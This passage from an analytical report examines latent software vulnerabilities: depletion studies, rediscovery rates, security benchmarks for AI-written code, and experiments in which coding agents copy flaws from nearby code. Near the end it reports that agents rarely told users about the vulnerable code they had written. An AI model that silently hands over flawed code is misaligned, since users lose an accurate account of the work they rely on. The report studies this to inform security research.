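| Windows NT 4.0 | August 1996 | 111 | +0.06 | 0.59 |
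| Solaris 2.5.1 | May 1996 | 106 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | March 2000 | 39 | −0.31 | 0.17 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | August 2000 | 51 | −0.63 | 0.17 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if the true rate were constant. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and none of the four is close.

Rescorla then took 1,391 vulnerabilities from many programs and grouped them by the year of the first affected release. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries over time. When he combined all the vulnerabilities, discoveries fell with age, and the fitted curve implies that people find half of the flaws within about 2.8 years. (The paper gives 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another.) The curve also implies that the programs had contained 1,521 flaws, so people had already found more than 90% of them. But Rescorla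 considered the combined data biased towards a decline, partly because they couldn't include flaws found after the study ended (right-censoring).

He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate, which is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. Three of the four slopes in the table are negative, and with so few flaws per quarter, a slow decline would be hard to detect.

In 2006, Ozment and Schechter tested the claim in *Milk or Wine* using OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They reasoned that if even OpenBSD showed no decline, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. They started with version 2.3, released in May 1998, and collected the vulnerabilities reported over the next seven and a half years. They read earlier versions of the code by hand to find when each flaw first appeared. Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87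 were already present in version 2.3.

Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter also used the Laplace test, which checks whether events cluster towards the start or the end of a period. It showed signs of a decline after four years and a statistically significant decline after six. They tried seven reliability models, only one of which fitted the data and predicted new reports acceptably. According to this model, the rate had fallen from one report every 20 days to one every 42, and people had found 67.6% of the old flaws. That would leave about 40 still hidden in code more than seven years old.

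Ozment and Schechter suspected that Rescorla's data were at fault, because ICAT often omitted older versions that a flaw also affected. Rescorla knew about this problem. The omissions make flaws look younger than they are, which should exaggerate a decline, so they probably don't explain why he didn't find one.

The short period of data is a better explanation for two of Rescorla's systems, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat 7.0. ICAT covered only about three years of each, and the decline in OpenBSD took longer than that to appear. A short period doesn't explain the results for Windows NT or Solaris, which he could follow for more than six years. Those two systems may have contained many more flaws than OpenBSD, whose developers had done a large audit before version 2.2. People may also have searched them harder as they became more popular. Neither study could measure how many people were looking for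 flaws, or how skilled they were.

Even the OpenBSD result weakened with more data. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had estimated an earlier and faster decline, but Ozment later added a note telling readers to use the 2006 figures instead.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities. In both projects, the number of vulnerabilities per million lines of code fell from release to release. Newly written code did not become clearly safer, so the improvement came mainly from repairs to old code. However, they could count only flaws found by 2020, and people had had less time to find flaws in the last few releases, so those releases look safer than they are (an effect called right-censoring).

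Lbath and colleagues, writing during the 2026 surge in disclosures, still describe depletion as an open question. OpenBSD is good evidence that careful work can reduce the number of flaws in code that rarely changes. For most other software, nobody knows whether the supply is shrinking.

### When two people find the same flaw

Rediscovery is another clue to how many flaws a program has. If there are few, two people searching independently should often find the same one. In the invented example, a second searcher has an 18% chance of finding a given flaw in program A within a year, and a 0.2% chance in program B.

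For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability) that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. All were for flaws without a public fix. Ablon and Bogart checked what share of these flaws other people had since found and made public. The median share was 0.87% in 90 days and 5.76% in one year. Over the full 14 years, the share was 40%.

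They also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before the flaw becomes public. At a constant discovery rate, about 13% would become public each year, more than twice the median yearly share of 5.76%. That median is only a rough guide because the yearly shares varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the collection is small and may not be typical. Ablon and Bogart also could not have known if another secret group had found the same flaw and kept quiet.

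Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more overlap. Of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, 12.7% had at least two independent discoverers. The share was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure.

The 12.7% is not a yearly rate, so it doesn't directly contradict the RAND figure. The two studies also looked at different kinds of flaw. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who develop secret exploits and people who publish their findings look for different flaws and use different methods. People who report bugs to a vendor may run similar tools on the same new release, in which case they will often find the same flaws. Some of the clustering in the first month is unavoidable, because nobody can rediscover a flaw in the latest version once it has been fixed.

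Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for a low rediscovery rate, which can both be true. Flaws may be so common that people keep finding different ones, or each flaw may be very hard to find. A low rate therefore does not prove that a program has many flaws. They also describe flaws that disappeared when developers rewrote the code for other reasons. If the private group had not found these flaws first, there would be no record of them.

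### What a low count means

Program A and program B had almost the same number of discoveries in their first year, although one contained a hundred times as many flaws. Two equally flawed programs can also have very different records if more people search one of them. Shi and colleagues counted an average of 3.86 hidden flaws per million lines in OpenBSD and 45.94 in Firefox over the periods they studied, including only flaws that somebody later found. Firefox may have worse code, but it also has far more users, and its developers pay people to report flaws. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this extra attention may have affected the comparison.

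Changes over time are just as ambiguous. A drop in the number of fixes may mean that fewer flaws remain or that fewer people are fixing them. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of vulnerability fixes in Mozilla's software and the web server Tomcat rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, studied a decade of vulnerabilities and concluded that circumstances outside a program affect the discovery rate much more than the program's quality does.

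Security experts have long disagreed about how to interpret a product's record of reported flaws. In the mailing-list post *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, Christey (2006) argued that a long history of bugs is no guide to how secure a product is today. He preferred to ask how thoroughly people had audited the code, who they were, and how complicated the remaining flaws were. Cowan (2006) replied on the same list that past performance is often one of the best predictors available, because a product's security changes only through outside intervention, such as a new maintainer, and even then only gradually. Cowan's argument works best for a project with stable developers and a steady level of searching for flaws. Code from a new AI model has neither, so a low number of reported flaws in its first year is weak evidence that the code is secure.

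## Laboratory tests of code written with AI

Reports of real vulnerabilities come in slowly, and their number depends on who is searching. Researchers can avoid the wait by writing a programming task that has both a safe and an unsafe solution, giving it to a model and checking which one the model produces. Because they chose the task, they know what could go wrong and where to look.

The display-name feature would make a typical task. The prompt would ask for a function that saves a user's new name, without mentioning length limits or attackers. Researchers usually leave security out of the prompt to see what a model does by default. Most then judge the code using either static analysis or a prepared attack.

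### Scanning the code or attacking it

A static analyser comes with many patterns for vulnerable code, so researchers can apply it to new tasks with little effort. In *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), von Arx, Mündler and colleagues note that analysers raise false alarms, miss real flaws, and vary in accuracy across programming languages and frameworks. They add that many are paid services that vendors keep updating, which makes measurements hard for other teams to repeat.

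The alternative is to run the finished program and attack it. For the display-name feature, a prepared exploit could send a 68-byte name and then request a page that only administrators may see. If the page comes back, the program is vulnerable. An exploit that uses only a program's public interface also works on equivalent programs written in other languages. However, each task needs new exploits, and these can miss a slightly different flaw.

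Suppose a model does write a length check, but with the wrong limit:

```c
if (request->length > 65)
    return ERROR;
memcpy(session->name, request->data, request->length);
```

The limit should be 64. The program rejects the 68-byte name, so the exploit fails and the researchers record the code as secure. A 65-byte name would still overwrite one byte of the administrator number, and one nonzero byte is enough. A simple analyser that only looks for a check before the copying line would also miss this. A better one would compare the limit with the size of the space.

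One flaw can also prevent an exploit from detecting another. In one of the deliberately insecure web applications that Sun and colleagues built, their test for poorly protected credentials did not trigger because a missing permission check had already exposed the same data. False alarms are rarer but do occur. Von Arx and colleagues excluded attacks meant to exhaust a program's memory or processing time from their main results, because programs often failed these tests for not handling loads that were never specified in the task.

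### Copilot and the 40% figure

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2022), the best-known early study, tested GitHub Copilot, which then mainly completed code as a programmer typed. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues wrote 89 scenarios in which a completion could introduce a serious weakness, and Copilot produced 1,689 programs for them. The researchers found about 40% of the programs vulnerable, using a static analyser and inspecting the code themselves where the analyser was inconclusive.

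Pearce and colleagues chose every scenario for its risk, so the 40% figure does not measure how often ordinary Copilot code was vulnerable. Most everyday changes, such as rewording a label or adding a column to a report, offer few chances to create a vulnerability. If one task in twenty were as risky as these scenarios and Copilot failed 40% of those, it would introduce a vulnerability in 2% of all tasks. The true share of risky tasks is unknown and surely differs between a game and a payment system. The experiment also had no human programmers for comparison, so it could not show whether Copilot introduced vulnerabilities more often than the people using it would.

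### Veracode's series since 2025

Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, has run a test of this kind on new models since July 2025. In the test, described in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), a model completes 80 functions from comments that say what each should do. The tasks cover four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four CWE classes, with five tasks for each combination. Veracode then checks the results with its own static analyser.

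The four classes are SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection. Weak cryptography is the use of an unsafe encryption method. In cross-site scripting, a program puts a user's text into a web page without neutralising it, so another visitor's browser may run it as code. In log injection, a user's text reaches a log file unfiltered, so a display name that contains a line break could add a false entry, such as a record of a login that never happened.

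The average pass rate barely changed for a year. It was 55% in both the first report and spring 2026, and Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) reported 56% in July. In October, Veracode (2026) reported an average of 62%, which it called the first meaningful gain since 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest pass rate, at 73%.

These two models raised the record by only one point. The announcement gives the previous high as 68%, GPT-5.5's score in July, but a year earlier Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5. If each model attempts each of the 80 tasks once, a single task is worth 1.25 points, and a model that passes 58 tasks scores 72.5%, which could be rounded to 72% or 73%.

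The blogger Jeroen Vonk checked the October numbers in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026). The class results were as follows, with the spring figures added:

| Class | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
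| Average of the four | 49% | 49% | 50.4% |
| Published overall average | 55% | 56% | 62% |

Each class has twenty tasks, so the last two rows should agree. Vonk noticed the gap in the October release, but all three releases have it. The October results by language average 52.9%, which doesn't match 62% either. Vonk also reports averages of 55% for large models and 51% for small ones, both below the supposed overall figure.

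One possible explanation is that the breakdowns include many older models. If so, the newest models may have improved at cross-site scripting by much more than three points, because the older results would dilute the change. The overall averages are also hard to compare, because July's 56% covers more than 100 models tested over several years, while October's 62% covers the 18 models on that month's leaderboard. Of the eleven new models in July, six scored between 50% and 53% and the best scored 68%, so their average was between about 53% and 60%. October's average was therefore about two to nine points higher than that of July's new models, and some of that gain may reflect a different selection of models.

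The large differences between vulnerability classes are more reliable, because they have appeared in every release. In Veracode's first report, models failed 86% of the cross-site scripting tasks and 88% of the log injection tasks. The company's explanation is that a model can avoid SQL injection by recognising a familiar pattern in one line, but to avoid the other two, it must follow a user's text through the program. Vonk adds that cross-site scripting usually has a standard remedy, a safe function that modern web frameworks often apply by default, while log injection has no such function.

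The scanner's strictness may also contribute. A model that completes one function often has no information about where the function's input comes from. If the code that calls the function has already removed line breaks, logging the text is harmless. Filtering it again is safer, but many competent programmers wouldn't bother. A static analyser that flags every unfiltered log entry would count their code as a failure.

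Java has the lowest pass rate of the four languages, at 29% in spring and 31% in October, while the others are between 57% and 64%. Veracode suspects that models have learned from millions of lines of old Java code that predate modern security frameworks, which is plausible but untested. The company also compares its security results with the share of code that has correct syntax, which exceeds 95%. But code with correct syntax may still do the wrong thing, and even a function that does nothing would be free of SQL injection vulnerabilities. The series therefore doesn't measure how often a model writes code that is both useful and safe.

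The company has a commercial interest in the results. Vonk points out that its October article concludes that a mid-tier model combined with the company's scanner is safer than a top model without one. This interest is less of a concern for the ranking of models, which were all tested with the same analyser, than for the claim that nearly half of all generated code is dangerous. The tasks behind that claim, like the Copilot scenarios, all had room for a flaw.

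### Code that works and is also secure

BaxBench, which Vero and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests each program for both function and security. A model writes the whole backend of a web application, the part that runs on the server and handles users' requests. The 392 tasks combine each of 28 applications with each of 14 programming frameworks. Security experts wrote the tests and exploits by hand, spending about three hours on each application.

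Von Arx and colleagues automated most of this work. In their system, GPT-5 invents an application and writes its specification, and four models write sample solutions. GPT-5 then writes tests of the intended functions, looks for weaknesses in the solutions and writes an exploit for each. The system tests each exploit on two versions of the same program, one with the weakness and one without. It creates the missing version from a plain description of the weakness, without using the exploit's code, and keeps the exploit only if it works on the vulnerable version and fails on the other. A new application takes about two hours, plus fifteen minutes of human checking, and costs less than four dollars.

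They used the system to build AutoBaxBench, which has 40 new applications in three levels of difficulty. The level depends mainly on the number of endpoints, the addresses at which a program accepts a particular kind of request. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model from September 2025, had the best scores:

| Benchmark | Applications | Average endpoints | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
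| BaxBench | 28 | 1.9 | 81% | 60% |
| AutoBaxBench, easy | 10 | 1 | 81% | 36% |
| AutoBaxBench, medium | 20 | 3 | 84% | 40% |
| AutoBaxBench, hard | 10 | 5 | 83% | 25% |
| AutoBaxBench, all | 40 | 2.9 | 83% | 36% |

A program "works" if it passes all the functional tests, and it "works and is secure" if every exploit also fails. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed at around 28% on the second measure.

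Suppose Claude 4.5 Sonnet writes 100 programs for AutoBaxBench. Of these, 83 work, and 36 of those 83 resist every exploit. A developer who runs the functional tests will discard the 17 broken programs and keep the other 83, of which 47, or about 57%, are vulnerable.

Dividing one rate by the other can change how two models compare. Here are two invented ones:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
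| Programs that work, out of 100 | 50 | 90 |
| Programs that work and are secure | 30 | 45 |
| Secure share of working programs | 60% | 50% |
| Working programs with a vulnerability | 20 | 45 |

Model B scores higher on code that both works and is secure. It also produces more than twice as many vulnerable programs that pass the functional tests, because it completes tasks that model A fails. A model that gets better at writing working software can therefore score higher on the benchmark and still add more latent vulnerabilities.

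The AutoBaxBench results look much worse than the 73% at the top of the October leaderboard, but the scoring is stricter. A Veracode task checks for one class of weakness, while an AutoBaxBench application is tested with exploits for 2.6 classes on average, and a program has to withstand all of them. If a program had a 73% chance of avoiding each class, independently of the others, it would have about a 44% chance (0.73^2.6) of avoiding them all. Of the programs that worked, 36 of 83 (43%) were secure. The models and tasks differ, so the close match is partly luck, but the two results could be consistent.

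Scores also depend on how thorough the attacks are. Von Arx and colleagues had their system write new tests for the original 28 BaxBench applications, and ran both these and the experts' tests on the same programs. The new exploits marked more than twice as many programs as insecure. In eleven of the 28 applications, they covered the same vulnerability as the experts' exploits but more thoroughly, for example by trying more kinds of attack. In six, they covered additional classes of vulnerability. The researchers checked all 71 new exploits by hand and found only one that was unsound, so most of the extra detections were probably real flaws that the experts' exploits had missed.

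The new exploits, in turn, missed 164 programs that the experts' exploits had caught, mostly ones that stored passwords as plain text. A tester has to look in the database to find this flaw, because users can log in normally and no request returns anything it shouldn't.

Newer models probably do better on these tasks. Sun and colleagues adapted 24 of the applications into 96 tasks for three agents from 2026, running Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3. Asking them to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities made all three agents' code substantially more secure, so they could avoid some of these flaws but didn't by default. In a study by Von Arx and colleagues, giving a model an agent's tools had a smaller effect, improving performance slightly but leaving most of the gap between working code and secure code.

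### Tasks inside existing projects

Professional programmers spend most of their time changing software that already exists. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues took 200 feature requests from open-source projects. A human programmer had originally written each feature with a vulnerability, which the project later fixed. The researchers removed each feature from an old copy of its project and asked a coding agent to write it again. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced a working feature in 61% of cases but a working and secure one in only 10.5%, so about five in six of its working features were vulnerable.

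This result is much worse than the one on AutoBaxBench, but these tasks were also selected more severely. Each had already misled at least one person, so human programmers would have started with a score of zero. The 10.5% is a poor guide to how often agents introduce flaws in ordinary work, but it does show that agents fail in many of the same places as people, including places where the project's own review had missed the human mistake.

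Sun and colleagues tested more recent models on tasks built from CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 known memory vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. For each vulnerability, CyberGym includes the old code, the repair and an input that makes the flawed program crash. The researchers looked for cases in which the repair changed a single function and similar code existed elsewhere in the project. They reviewed about 50 of the 253 candidates by hand and kept 20, from five projects. For each case, they deleted the code that contained the flaw, described what the missing code should do without mentioning the danger, and asked an agent to write it. An agent succeeded if the project compiled and the input from CyberGym no longer crashed it.

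GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of attempts when similar code elsewhere in the project was safe, but in only 42% when it was unsafe. Both figures are probably too high. Sun and colleagues ran no functional tests here, so code that compiles but does the wrong thing can count as a success. They also used only one crashing input per task, so an agent that avoided the old flaw but introduced a different one would pass.

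### When a programmer uses the model

The person who gives a model a task usually affects the code too. They may notice a flaw, or they may ask for something unsafe and accept the answer. To measure the combined effect, researchers have given some programmers an AI assistant and compared their code with code from programmers who had none.

Two experiments from 2023 reached different conclusions about how AI assistants affect the security of code. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people security-related tasks, such as encrypting a message and storing data in a database. Those who had an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues asked 58 students to write a shopping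 list in C as a linked list, in which each item contains the memory address of the next. Students with a Codex-based assistant made critical security mistakes at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one.

The tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Encryption requires specialised knowledge, and a programmer who lacks it can't easily tell whether the assistant's answer is safe. The shopping list requires careful handling of memory, and beginners often make mistakes with that even without an assistant, so the assistant had less room to make things worse. Both experiments were also small. If 40% of one group of 29 people and 50% of another group of the same size made a particular mistake, the standard error of the difference would be about 13 percentage points, which is larger than the difference. Codex was also far weaker than current models. It mostly suggested a few lines at a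 time, which the programmer could read before accepting.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on whether code written with AI is harder for other developers to extend. It had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application with an AI assistant, and others did so without one. The assistant reduced the median time by about 31%. Different developers were then randomly assigned the finished code and extended it without AI. They took about as long and produced code of about the same quality whether or not the original developer had used an assistant.

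This matters for latent vulnerabilities because a programmer who later rereads code might notice its mistakes. If AI-assisted code were much harder to understand, the second group should have struggled with it. But Borg and colleagues measured how easily developers could change the code, and did not count vulnerabilities or record whether anyone noticed one. A developer can extend the display-name feature quickly and well without looking at the copying line.

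Developers who use AI may also be less prepared to find mistakes in their own code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior engineers learn an unfamiliar Python library and gave a randomly chosen group AI help. On a quiz soon afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the largest difference on questions about finding errors in code. Participants who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who let it do the work. The quiz tested a new skill, so the effect may be smaller for experienced developers in a familiar language. The experiment did not measure security.

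### How often a flaw appears and how long it stays

All the benchmarks measure how often a model makes certain known mistakes. They count a flaw only if a scanner recognises it or a prepared attack triggers it, usually within minutes. A developer who ran the same scanner or attack would find the flaw the day it was introduced. If nobody does, the flaw may remain for years, and the benchmarks don't measure how long.

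Von Arx and colleagues acknowledge that, although models can now find deep vulnerabilities in existing code, inventing new tasks that require equally subtle reasoning is still an open challenge. A benchmark made of short tasks and quick attacks would probably not include anything as hard to trigger as the netfilter leak.

Suppose that a later model makes far fewer easy mistakes than an earlier one but just as many difficult ones. Li and Paxson's median lifetimes, 230 days for SQL injection and 781 for buffer overflows, can stand in for the two kinds. If both follow exponential distributions, about 11% of the SQL injections and 52% of the buffer overflows are still in the code after two years:

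| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injections written | 80 | 20 |
| Buffer overflows written | 20 | 20 |
| Total written | 100 | 40 |
| Still in the code after two years | 19 | 13 |

The number of flaws written falls by 60%, but the number left after two years falls by only about a third. The typical flaw from the later model also takes longer to find. The October results are weak evidence of such a shift, since models now mostly avoid SQL injection but have improved little on log injection. Vonk worries that reviewers will become less alert once the familiar mistakes disappear, and that the harder-to-find ones would then last even longer.

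## How coding agents copy flaws from existing code

Before writing new code, a coding agent usually searches the project for similar code and reads it. Some of that code contains latent vulnerabilities, and if the agent uses a flawed function as a template, it can repeat the flaw in several new places.

### Early evidence

In their Copilot study, Pearce and colleagues varied the code around one database task and found that Copilot was much more likely to write vulnerable code when a similar function in the file was vulnerable. With the original file, 6 of 25 completions were open to SQL injection. When they added a second database function that was safe, none of 18 completions were vulnerable, but when they made that function vulnerable, 17 of 18 were. Their other changes, such as rewording a comment, had much smaller effects.

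*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, reports a similar result for ordinary bugs. Codex wrote worse code when its prompt included three solved exercises with subtle bugs than when the three solutions were correct, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Telling it to write correct code despite any earlier bugs helped only a little. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that a single potential bug in unfinished code could more than halve a model's pass rate.

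Even flawed code that never runs can lead coding assistants to write more defects. Programmers often disable old code by turning it into a comment. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Comment Traps*, did this to 1,000 defective pieces of Python and asked two assistants, Copilot and Cursor, to write the missing part. The number of defects rose by 21% to 25% on average, depending on the assistant and model. Labelling the comment as vulnerable did little to prevent this. Only 207 of the 1,000 defects were vulnerabilities, and many of the others merely made the code harder to maintain.

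Some code editors now use a programmer's work to suggest the next change. In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) put unsafe file handling into a project's test code and then edited its production code. All 40 suggestions from four commercial editors were unsafe. The results include no matched runs with safe test code, so some suggestions might have been unsafe anyway.

### One task, different surroundings

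In these experiments, the researchers or the code editor chose what the model saw. An agent chooses what to read, so it could in principle ignore bad examples. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving agents identical tasks and changing only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project.

The first experiment used the 96 web tasks adapted from AutoBaxBench. The agent had to add a web backend to a project that was either empty or already contained up to five other applications. The new application didn't depend on the existing ones, and the prompt didn't mention them. Each existing application shared at least one possible class of weakness with the new one, and the researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of it.

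Each agent attempted every task three times, or 288 attempts per condition. The score is the share of attempts that both work and resist every prepared attack. The table shows differences in percentage points:

| Agent | Insecure neighbours vs none | Secure neighbours vs none | Secure vs insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
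| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

The average loss of 3.4 points is weak evidence by itself. For Claude Opus 5, the loss is six attempts out of 288. If all attempts were independent, the three-agent average would have a standard error of up to 2.4 points. The difference of 7.8 points between secure and insecure neighbours is more convincing because it is over three times that error. Both effects grew when the researchers raised the number of neighbours from one to five and told the agents to follow the existing style.

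The second experiment used the 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects in which GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 91% to 42%, the largest drop among five agents. The smallest drop was 25 percentage points, and the average was 35.4. The other four agents ran GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The 35.4 figure compares secure with insecure surrounding code, so it should be compared with the first experiment's 7.8, not its 3.4. The second experiment had no version without similar code, because the agents needed the rest of the project to do the task. Sun and colleagues think this need explains the larger effect, since an agent that has to read the surrounding code will rely on it more. The two experiments also tested the code differently. A web application had to pass functional tests and resist several kinds of attack, while the C and C++ code only had to compile and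 survive one input.

One of the tasks comes from OpenSC, software for smart cards. The agent had to write code that adds two bytes to the end of a file path. A function for another type of card already did almost the same thing. In simplified form, its secure version looks like this:

```c
path = parent_path;
if (path.len >= MAX_PATH_SIZE - 2)   /* only in the secure version */
    return ERROR;
path.value[path.len++] = file_id / 256;
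path.value[path.len++] = file_id % 256;
```

Without the check, a long path runs past the end of the space reserved for it, like the display name in the invented web service. In both versions of the project, GPT-5.6 Sol searched for similar functions, found this one and copied its logic. The attack failed in the secure project, where the agent had copied the check too, but crashed the program in the insecure project, where there was no check to copy. The secure result therefore doesn't show that the agent had thought about long paths.

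### House style, caution and irrelevant flaws

Many developers tell agents to follow a project's conventions. In the web experiment, that instruction increased both the benefit of secure neighbouring code and the harm from insecure neighbouring code. For example, GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbouring code doubled to 9 points. In the C and C++ projects, the gap between secure and insecure surroundings widened to between 39 and 55 points.

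In the web experiment, warning the agents not to bring in bugs from existing code removed Claude Opus 5's loss from insecure neighbouring code and reduced GLM 5.3's, but made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's. The warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code, compared with the instruction to follow house style. The agents seem to have relied less on existing code in general, without separating good examples from bad ones.

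A general reminder to follow security best practices worked better in some cases. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every attempt at the C and C++ tasks when the surrounding code was secure, but in only 68% when it was insecure. With either the warning or the reminder, the five agents' success rates were still 11 to 32 points lower when the surrounding code was insecure. Reminders may work better with newer models. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 50 prompts. Security instructions lowered the average share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and memory allocation flaws hardly changed.

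The agents mostly copied flaws that were relevant to the task. Weaknesses in the neighbouring code had small and inconsistent effects when they were of a type that could not occur in the new application, even when the prompt asked for the same style. An insecure project therefore seems to affect an agent's code mainly when it contains a flawed solution to a similar problem, rather than by making the agent careless in general.

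### How far the C and C++ result reaches

There were only 20 tasks, and 16 of them came from three projects, FFmpeg, Ghostscript and OpenSC. Each agent attempted every task five times in each version, but repeating the same tasks is no substitute for having more of them. Suppose the surrounding code determined the result of every attempt in about half of the tasks and made no difference in the rest. The standard error would then be about 11 points, so GPT-5.6 Sol's gap of 49 points would be uncertain by about 22 points (two standard errors) in either direction. The effect would still be large, but its size could differ a lot in other projects.

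The tasks were also far from typical. At each site, somebody had already made a mistake that led to a known memory flaw. The project also had to contain similar code, which was true of only 253 of the 804 flaws that were fixed by changing a single function. The researchers then made the similar code they had identified either all secure or all insecure. Real projects often contain both kinds, and an agent that sees one function with a check and one without might notice the difference.

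Testing for a single flaw could make the gap either too large or too small, because an agent that copies a function may also copy its other flaws, which the test would miss in both versions of a project.

The agents may also have remembered the original projects from their training data. Mentions of such memories appeared in 64% of GLM 5.3's reasoning records. In half of its attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source code but failed because it had no network access. Memories of the projects should have been equally useful in both versions, so they can't easily explain the gap. Human programmers also copy from nearby code, but the experiment didn't include any, so it can't show whether agents copy more often than people do.

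### Recognising a flaw and avoiding it

Sun and colleagues also asked three agents about the vulnerable code the agents had written for the C and C++ tasks in insecure surroundings. They made two copies of each conversation. In one, they asked the agent to review its code for bugs. In the other, they asked why it had written the code that way.

| Answer | GPT-6 Astra | GLM 5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Average |
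|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the flaw | 75.8% | 69.7% | 64.2% | 69.9% |
| Cited code with a similar flaw | 78.8% | 75.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% |

Agents rarely mentioned these flaws without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three agents in none.

An agent explains its code after writing it, so the explanation is not reliable evidence of what caused the agent to write that code. In this case, the explanation agrees with the experiment, in which changing the surrounding code also changed the code the agents wrote.

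A reviewer checks finished code for flaws, while an agent writing code has to decide how to implement a task whose description mentions only what the code should do. Similar code in the project offers a quick answer that appears to have worked for years. To avoid copying a flaw from it, the agent has to check the right line for problems without being prompted, and then depart from the project's example.

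Several studies support the view that models often have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it. *SoK: AI Secure Code Generation* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on a secure programming quiz with the share of their programs that were both working and secure. That share was 47.9 points lower than the quiz score for short functions and 72.9 points lower for web applications. These gaps overstate the problem, because programs that didn't run also counted as failures. Knowing a rule may also not be enough. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained for security knew that it should check a user's text before putting it into a web response. It checked that the text was valid UTF-8, a standard way to encode characters, but the attack used line breaks, which are valid UTF-8.

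Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, looked for knowledge of code security inside models, mainly in the small Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for pairs of secure and insecure programs. They then subtracted the average for the insecure programs from the average for the secure ones to get a direction that represents security. When the model wrote flawed code, its activations often pointed towards "insecure" as it produced the flaw. Adding the security direction to the activations made the code more secure.

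*Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found a similar mismatch for bugs in training data. By one measure, models assigned a higher probability to the corrected code than to the buggy code. But when they wrote code, they produced the bug more often than the fix, although their training data contained more fixes than bugs overall. Even when a model's reasoning mentioned security, between 5.4% and 61.1% of solutions failed security tests in *SecReason* (2026).

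The 69.9% recognition rate covers only code with a known flaw, so an agent that finds fault with almost everything would also score well. If 50 of 1,000 changes contained a flaw, and a review caught 70% of these but also flagged 10% of the sound changes, it would produce 35 correct warnings and 95 false ones. These numbers are invented except for the 70%, but they show why a high recognition rate doesn't make automatic review easy.

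### How copies accumulate

Sun and colleagues tested single tasks, but they worry that a copied flaw will become a template for the next one. A simple model shows how a flaw's lifetime affects this. Suppose that each hidden flaw leads to r copies a year and stays in the code for m years on average. It then produces R = r × m direct copies. Each copy also stays hidden for m years and produces R copies of its own, and so on:

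```
all copies = R + R² + R³ + ... = R / (1 − R),   if R is less than 1
```

The table compares average lifetimes of one and four years, with an invented rate of 0.2 copies a year:

| | One year | Four years |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copies (R) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Copies of those copies (R²) | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| All copies | 0.25 | 4 |

A flaw that lasts four times as long leaves sixteen times as many copies. If R reaches 1, at a lifetime of five years in this example, the number of copies grows without limit as long as people keep adding similar code.

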